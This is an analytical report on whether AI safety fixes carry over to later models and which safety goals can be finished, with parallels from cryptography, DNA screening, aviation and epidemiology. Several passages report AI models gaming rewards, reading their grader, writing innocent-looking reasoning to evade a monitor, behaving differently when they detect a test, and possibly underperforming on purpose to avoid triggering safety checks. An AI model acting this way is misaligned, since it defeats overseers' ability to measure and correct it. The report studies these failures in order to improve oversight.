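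Tests and fixes for reward hacking have the worst record of still working on the next model. In 2016 the examples of reward hacking were mostly thought experiments and games, but by 2026 it was distorting the measurements that companies and outside evaluators use to judge the companies' strongest models.

Oversight has improved because AI models can now grade other models' work at a scale that people could not manage. This works best when a program can check the answer. Models still lack the judgement that METR's new tasks require, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Oversight can also backfire. When Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model each time a monitor caught it planning to misbehave, the model learned to misbehave while writing innocent-looking reasoning.

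Safe exploration was a worry about robots that learn by trial and error in the real world. Developers now do most of this training in closed computer environments, where a mistake breaks nothing valuable. But an agent can explore the environment itself, including the program that grades it. At some stages of the o3 training run, the model searched for and read that program in up to a third of attempts on some tasks.

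The clearest gain on distributional shift has come in image recognition. In 2021 OpenAI compared an older classifier with its new model, CLIP. Both recognised 76 per cent of ordinary photographs in a standard test, but the older model recognised only 25 per cent of sketches of the same kinds of object, while CLIP recognised 60 per cent. Good behaviour has not transferred as well as recognition. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave chat-based safety training to a model that had learned to cheat. It then behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

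Most of the failures that researchers report in 2026 still fit under one of the list's five headings, which suggests that broad types of failure appear slowly. The main exception is a model that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested.

### Whether the record shows progress or resetting

Someone who believes that safety work accumulates can point to arithmetic errors that never returned, better handling of unfamiliar inputs, and methods that carry over to later models. Højmark and colleagues applied one technique to models from two companies, and AI graders work on any model that produces text. Developers also catch many problems. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared incidents of overt misbehaviour, because that made it more likely that OpenAI would notice something worse.

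There is also evidence for the resetting view. METR's enlarged task set became inadequate in just over three months, cheating recurred in successive models, and reward-seeking increased during the same training that made o3 capable. METR also says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

On the present evidence, knowledge of how to test and train models carries over fairly well to the next model, while a particular model's good behaviour carries over poorly. The clearest lasting gains are in reducing mistakes that a more capable model has no reason to make. Progress on failures that can earn a model a higher score, such as cheating, seems to reset with each new model, though the evidence comes from a few companies and covers only about two years. This fits Sun and colleagues' comparison of AI safety to the immune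 system, which learns from each infection but still has to fight the next one.

### A measurement that would decide

Researchers could measure the carry-over directly by testing successive models for the same failure in the same way, with and without the old fix. Suppose a developer's fix cuts some form of deception from 20 per cent of trials to 2 per cent, a 90 per cent reduction. The developer then trains the next model twice, once without the fix and once with it unchanged. If deception occurs in 20 per cent of trials without the fix and 11 per cent with it, the reduction is 45 per cent, so half the protection has carried over. Repeating this for several generations and many kinds of failure would give an estimate of c.

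Comparing only the finished models would not show whether the old fix still works. A low rate of the problem in the new model might instead mean that developers found a new fix or that more capable models do not have the problem. Training a second full-sized model without the old fix would be expensive, but developers could test with and without it on smaller models or in the later stages of training alone.

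The measurements would have to be precise. Jerry Kaplan gives the example of a failure rate that rises from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent, and asks how anyone would know that the change was real. By the usual formula, a study needs about 4,000 independent trials of each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the standard level of significance. Kaplan's method usefully includes testing the same model twice to confirm that the difference is close to zero. When a test finds no change, the method also involves reporting how large a change could have been missed.

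Evaluation awareness is the hardest obstacle, because a newer model may recognise an old test that its predecessor did not. Testers could run each model with its reasoning on and off, vary what they tell it about the test's purpose, and compare the results with samples from real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Because a model might take claims in the prompt for part of a test, they could also adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues, which changes the model's beliefs through training instead.

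Existing studies only partly address whether tests and fixes for one model still work on the next. Højmark and colleagues followed one failure through four stages of a single run, and Anthropic's audits score the same kind of awareness in four models. Neither followed a fix from one generation to the next. If most tests and fixes for potentially catastrophic failures still worked on later models, a growing population of models would be much less worrying. If few did, developers would need to redo most of the safety work before each release.

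## Which safety goals can be finished and which must be kept up

Developers may have to redo much of their safety work for every new model, but they and others can still finish some safety goals. Whether a goal can be finished depends on what people measure progress against. In an asteroid survey, the total number of asteroids to find barely changes, while other goals have totals that grow, or no total at all.

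| Goal | Progress is measured against | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that a system has some property | A precise statement | Use outside the proof's assumptions |
| Cover everything on a list | The length of the list | Newcomers that do not comply |
| Defend against a fixed level of capability | The attacks possible at that level | Attackers who reach it before the defences are ready |
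| Stay secure against the best attacker | The strongest attack anyone can mount | Better attackers |
| Keep accidents per use low | The number of uses | A rise in the rate at any time |

### What a proof covers

A correct proof stays correct, so the 2017 proofs about collision-avoidance networks for drones will hold as long as anyone runs those networks, however capable other AI systems become. But a proven statement may not match the protection people need.

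This happened with HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. A digital signature lets the recipient check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK's designers claimed that it had several further protections, known together as BUFF, and cited a 2024 analysis by other cryptographers. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refutes that claim for the scheme exactly as specified. Several of the BUFF definitions let an attacker choose the public key, which other people use to check signatures. HAWK's reference software barely checks whether a key is sound, so an attacker can register a weak one.

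Checking a proof by computer does not remove this problem. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that machine-checked proofs depend heavily on how people formulate the theorem, and that human experts often have to check the formulation.

### Coverage of a list that can grow

Biologists can order DNA of any sequence from companies that make it. Someone could order parts of a dangerous virus this way, so many suppliers screen orders for hazardous sequences. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) lists the 2030 targets set by Sentinel Bio, an American non-profit. By then, more than 80 per cent of companies that sell synthetic DNA, or benchtop machines for making it, should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of suppliers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic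 tests.

Sentinel Bio's target is a share of companies, whereas the available figures are shares of orders and of capacity. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites an expert estimate that 20 per cent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. Members of an industry consortium with screening standards have about 80 per cent of global commercial capacity, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's page *Common Mechanism to Prevent Illicit Gene Synthesis*. Neither figure shows how many companies screen. If ten large suppliers handled 80 per cent of orders and 90 small ones handled the rest, 80 per cent of orders could be screened even if only one company in ten did any screening. An attacker needs just one supplier that does not screen, so the share of companies is the more useful figure.

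New suppliers can lower that share even if nobody stops screening. Coverage behaves like completeness in the earlier model of arriving hazards, which settles at r/(r + g). Suppose 80 of 100 suppliers screen their orders. If ten more open within a year and do not screen, eight of the 20 existing non-screeners have to start to hold coverage at 80 per cent. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit requirement to screen.

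The list of things to screen can grow too. Monrad and colleagues report that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because new techniques can assemble genomes from short pieces of DNA. A US policy issued on 5 November 2026 covers every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code). It also requires benchtop machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the rules bind only buyers with federal research money. Even if all of those buyers complied, a privately funded customer could still buy from a supplier that checks nothing.

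The share of AI developers with a published safety framework, a document that sets out how a company will assess and limit severe risks, likewise depends on which companies are counted. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) names eight companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in December 2025. Five of them (63 per cent) had frameworks. By July 2026 the institute had added the French company Mistral, which had none, so the share in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) fell to five out of nine (56 per cent), even though no company had withdrawn a framework.

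Even if every AI company had a safety framework, that would be little evidence of the frameworks' quality. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave twelve frameworks a median score of about 18 per cent. A company that adopted every leading practice then in use among its peers would have scored only 54 per cent.

### Preparing before a capability spreads

A defence is more likely to stay finished if it targets a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a known pathogen. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes such targets from the frontier in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, and few organisations can afford it. But once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly, so almost any fixed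 capability eventually becomes cheap.

Toner concludes that governments can't keep a dangerous capability from spreading for ever, but they can prepare while it is still scarce. She calls this time an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do, and it ends when the capability is widely available. If matching a capability costs C at first, an attacker can spend B, and the cost falls by a factor of k each year, the attacker can afford it after

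years = ln(C / B) / ln k

If a model first costs $100 million to train, an attacker with a budget of $100,000 could afford to train one as capable after 6.3 years if costs fall threefold a year, or after three years if they fall tenfold. The wait is much shorter if someone steals the model or publishes its weights, because the attacker then pays only to run it. Toner thinks it often takes only a couple of years for something that needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip.

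Developers can extend the buffer by delaying open releases, and forecasters can extend it by recognising a dangerous capability sooner. Defenders could use the time to stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines that work against many pathogens, or help power companies rework their computer security. The 2024 paper *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* urged more of this work alongside limits on AI capabilities.

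Each of these tasks is finite, but every new dangerous capability starts another. If one appears every year and each takes three years to prepare for, defenders are preparing for three at any time. If one appears every four months, they are preparing for nine. Toner is pessimistic about our chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together. A new technique could also end a buffer without warning by making models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Toner does not extend her argument to AI systems that escape human control, because societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than people.

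### How HAWK lost half its strength

When the goal is to stay secure against the best available attacker, a long record of success can end within days. In 2022 the US standards agency NIST asked for additional digital signature schemes that quantum computers could not break. On 14 May 2026 it moved HAWK and eight other schemes into the third round of review (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The one researcher working with it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

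HAWK relies on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. It starts with a simple grid and disguises it with a secret transformation, and anyone who can undo the disguise has the key. Researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would help an attacker, but they did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's grid. Mythos found one. Straznickas and Weis (2026) prove in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that an attacker can use it to recover the key by repeatedly finding the shortest vector in a lattice of dimension n/2 + 1, where n sets the size of the scheme.

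The work still grows exponentially with n, but with roughly half the exponent. For HAWK-256, a small version the designers had provided as a challenge, the work dropped from an expected 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Doubling the key size would restore the old level of security, but HAWK would lose the efficiency that was its main attraction. The designers withdrew it from the competition.

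Comparing 60 hours with two years exaggerates what the AI model did. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher also reached similar results later that week. Green adds that the attack extends well-known tools and involves no fundamentally new mathematics. HAWK had survived for two years because nobody had combined those tools in the right way. That kind of survival is much weaker evidence of security when reviewers can try many more combinations.

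Designers can leave a margin for better attackers. If an attack halves the exponent, a scheme built to require 2^128 steps to break drops to 2^64, which a well-funded attacker could manage, while one built for 2^256 drops to 2^128, which is still far out of reach. HAWK's team knowingly pushed for maximum efficiency, and Ducas says they went one step too far. Developers who try to stop people from extracting dangerous help from an AI model also face improving attackers, but they have no equivalent of key length to calculate a margin from.

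### Rates that people keep low

Airlines and their regulators measure safety by accidents per flight. The International Air Transport Association counted one accident for every 456,000 flights in 2011–2015 and one for every 810,000 in 2020–2024. Calculating these rates doesn't require knowing how many ways an aircraft can fail, and the rates remain meaningful when airlines introduce new aircraft types. AI developers could track serious errors per million tasks in the same way.

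No number of safe flights completes a goal like preventing plane crashes, because the next flight can still crash. A falling accident rate can also hide a rising number of accidents. If people give AI agents ten times as many tasks and the accident rate per task halves, there are five times as many accidents. The rate is also a poor guide to a catastrophe that might happen once, because it reflects only accidents common enough to appear in the data.

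### Smallpox and influenza

Public health has examples of both a finished goal and one that needs constant upkeep. When the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. For influenza, by contrast, WHO experts meet twice a year to recommend strains for the next vaccine. The vaccine's estimated effectiveness in the United States was 60 per cent in the 2010–11 season and 19 per cent in 2014–15.

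Smallpox infected only people, so once human cases stopped, no animals could reintroduce it, but influenza also circulates in birds and pigs. The smallpox vaccine worked against every strain and protected people for years, whereas influenza viruses change enough to escape earlier immunity. Almost everyone with smallpox developed a recognisable rash, so health workers could trace each case and vaccinate the people around it without having to vaccinate the whole population. This is harder with influenza because many infected people have no symptoms.

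An effective fix and a closed population may not be enough to eliminate a problem if most cases are invisible. Polio has good vaccines and no animal host, but most infected people show no symptoms, and the eradication campaign that began in 1988 has still not finished.

Most AI hazards resemble influenza more than smallpox on all three points. Modified models keep appearing, and nobody can recall downloaded copies. Fixes can stop working on the next model, and a model that detects a test can behave differently during it, so that testers miss its faults. The closest match to smallpox is a specific fault in a model that only its developer runs, because the developer can replace every copy at once.

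Even eradication needed some upkeep. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold the smallpox virus. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported rebuilding horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had bought from a supplier for about $100,000. Screening DNA orders is therefore partly a way of keeping smallpox eradicated.

### Goals without a finish line

The main argument for upkeep goals is that they still work as new hazards appear and the number of systems grows. Laboratories that monitor influenza can respond to a strain nobody predicted, and an accident rate still makes sense when there are ten times as many systems. Neither depends on an estimate of how many hazards remain.

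But when a safety goal has no end point, it is hard to tell whether an organisation has failed or only adjusted its plans. If a company raises its limit on acceptable risk by 5 per cent at each of eight revisions, the limit ends up 48 per cent higher, though no single change looked large. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety framework since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. Revisions can just as easily tighten a policy as loosen it, so the number of versions does not show whether the framework has become weaker.

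In one respect, though, the frameworks have clearly become looser. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger levels. Anthropic, for example, now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to treat the grades with caution, but anyone can check the change in the pledges by comparing the published versions. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice a company applying an unchanged policy less strictly.

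### Dated targets with a rule for resetting them

A goal can combine a finite target and a deadline with a rule for when to replace the target. The US policy on DNA screening comes fairly close. It takes full effect in October 2027 and requires a review at least every four years. Four years is slow for this field, since Monrad and colleagues had to change their strategy because of advances within the previous six months. NTI wants Congress to require a review of the rules every two years. Sentinel Bio has a dated target and promises to adapt its plans, even by giving screening less priority, but it has not said what would trigger a change.

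Rules for AI developers use both the calendar and capability to trigger reviews. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to update their safety frameworks at least once a year. A state department must also recommend changes to the law every year, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). An annual review is hard to postpone quietly, but a company can complete one without making its targets stricter.

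The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI ties the reset to capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the code's rule that signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. When a model reaches the top tier, its developer has to add another. There is therefore always a tier above the model's current level, however fast capabilities grow, though the developer chooses where to set it. All twelve company frameworks that METR compared had a policy for updates, but only nine had capability thresholds to reset.

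Safety cases can also include a rule for when to reopen them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of British nuclear plants review theirs in full every ten years and also when they change the plant. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes much more frequent, partly automated revision. Software would link the claims in the argument to measurements and alert the developer when a measurement no longer supported a claim. If a safety case assumed that a model could not carry out a cyberattack unaided, a high score on a new hacking test would reopen it. The alert depends on accurate measurement, so a model that deliberately did badly on the test would not trigger it.

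Resetting a target makes it harder to compare results from one year to the next. Statisticians who measure inflation have the same problem when they change the basket of goods, so they price the old and new baskets over the same period. AI developers could do the same. For example, Anthropic's 2027 interpretability goal has no known total of flaws to measure against, but an outside auditor could supply one by planting flaws. The auditor would set the share that the company's tools must detect by the end of 2027. Each year, the auditor would test the tools on a new set of flaws as well as the old one. A lower score on only the new set would probably mean that its flaws were harder to detect, while a lower score on both would mean that the tools had deteriorated.
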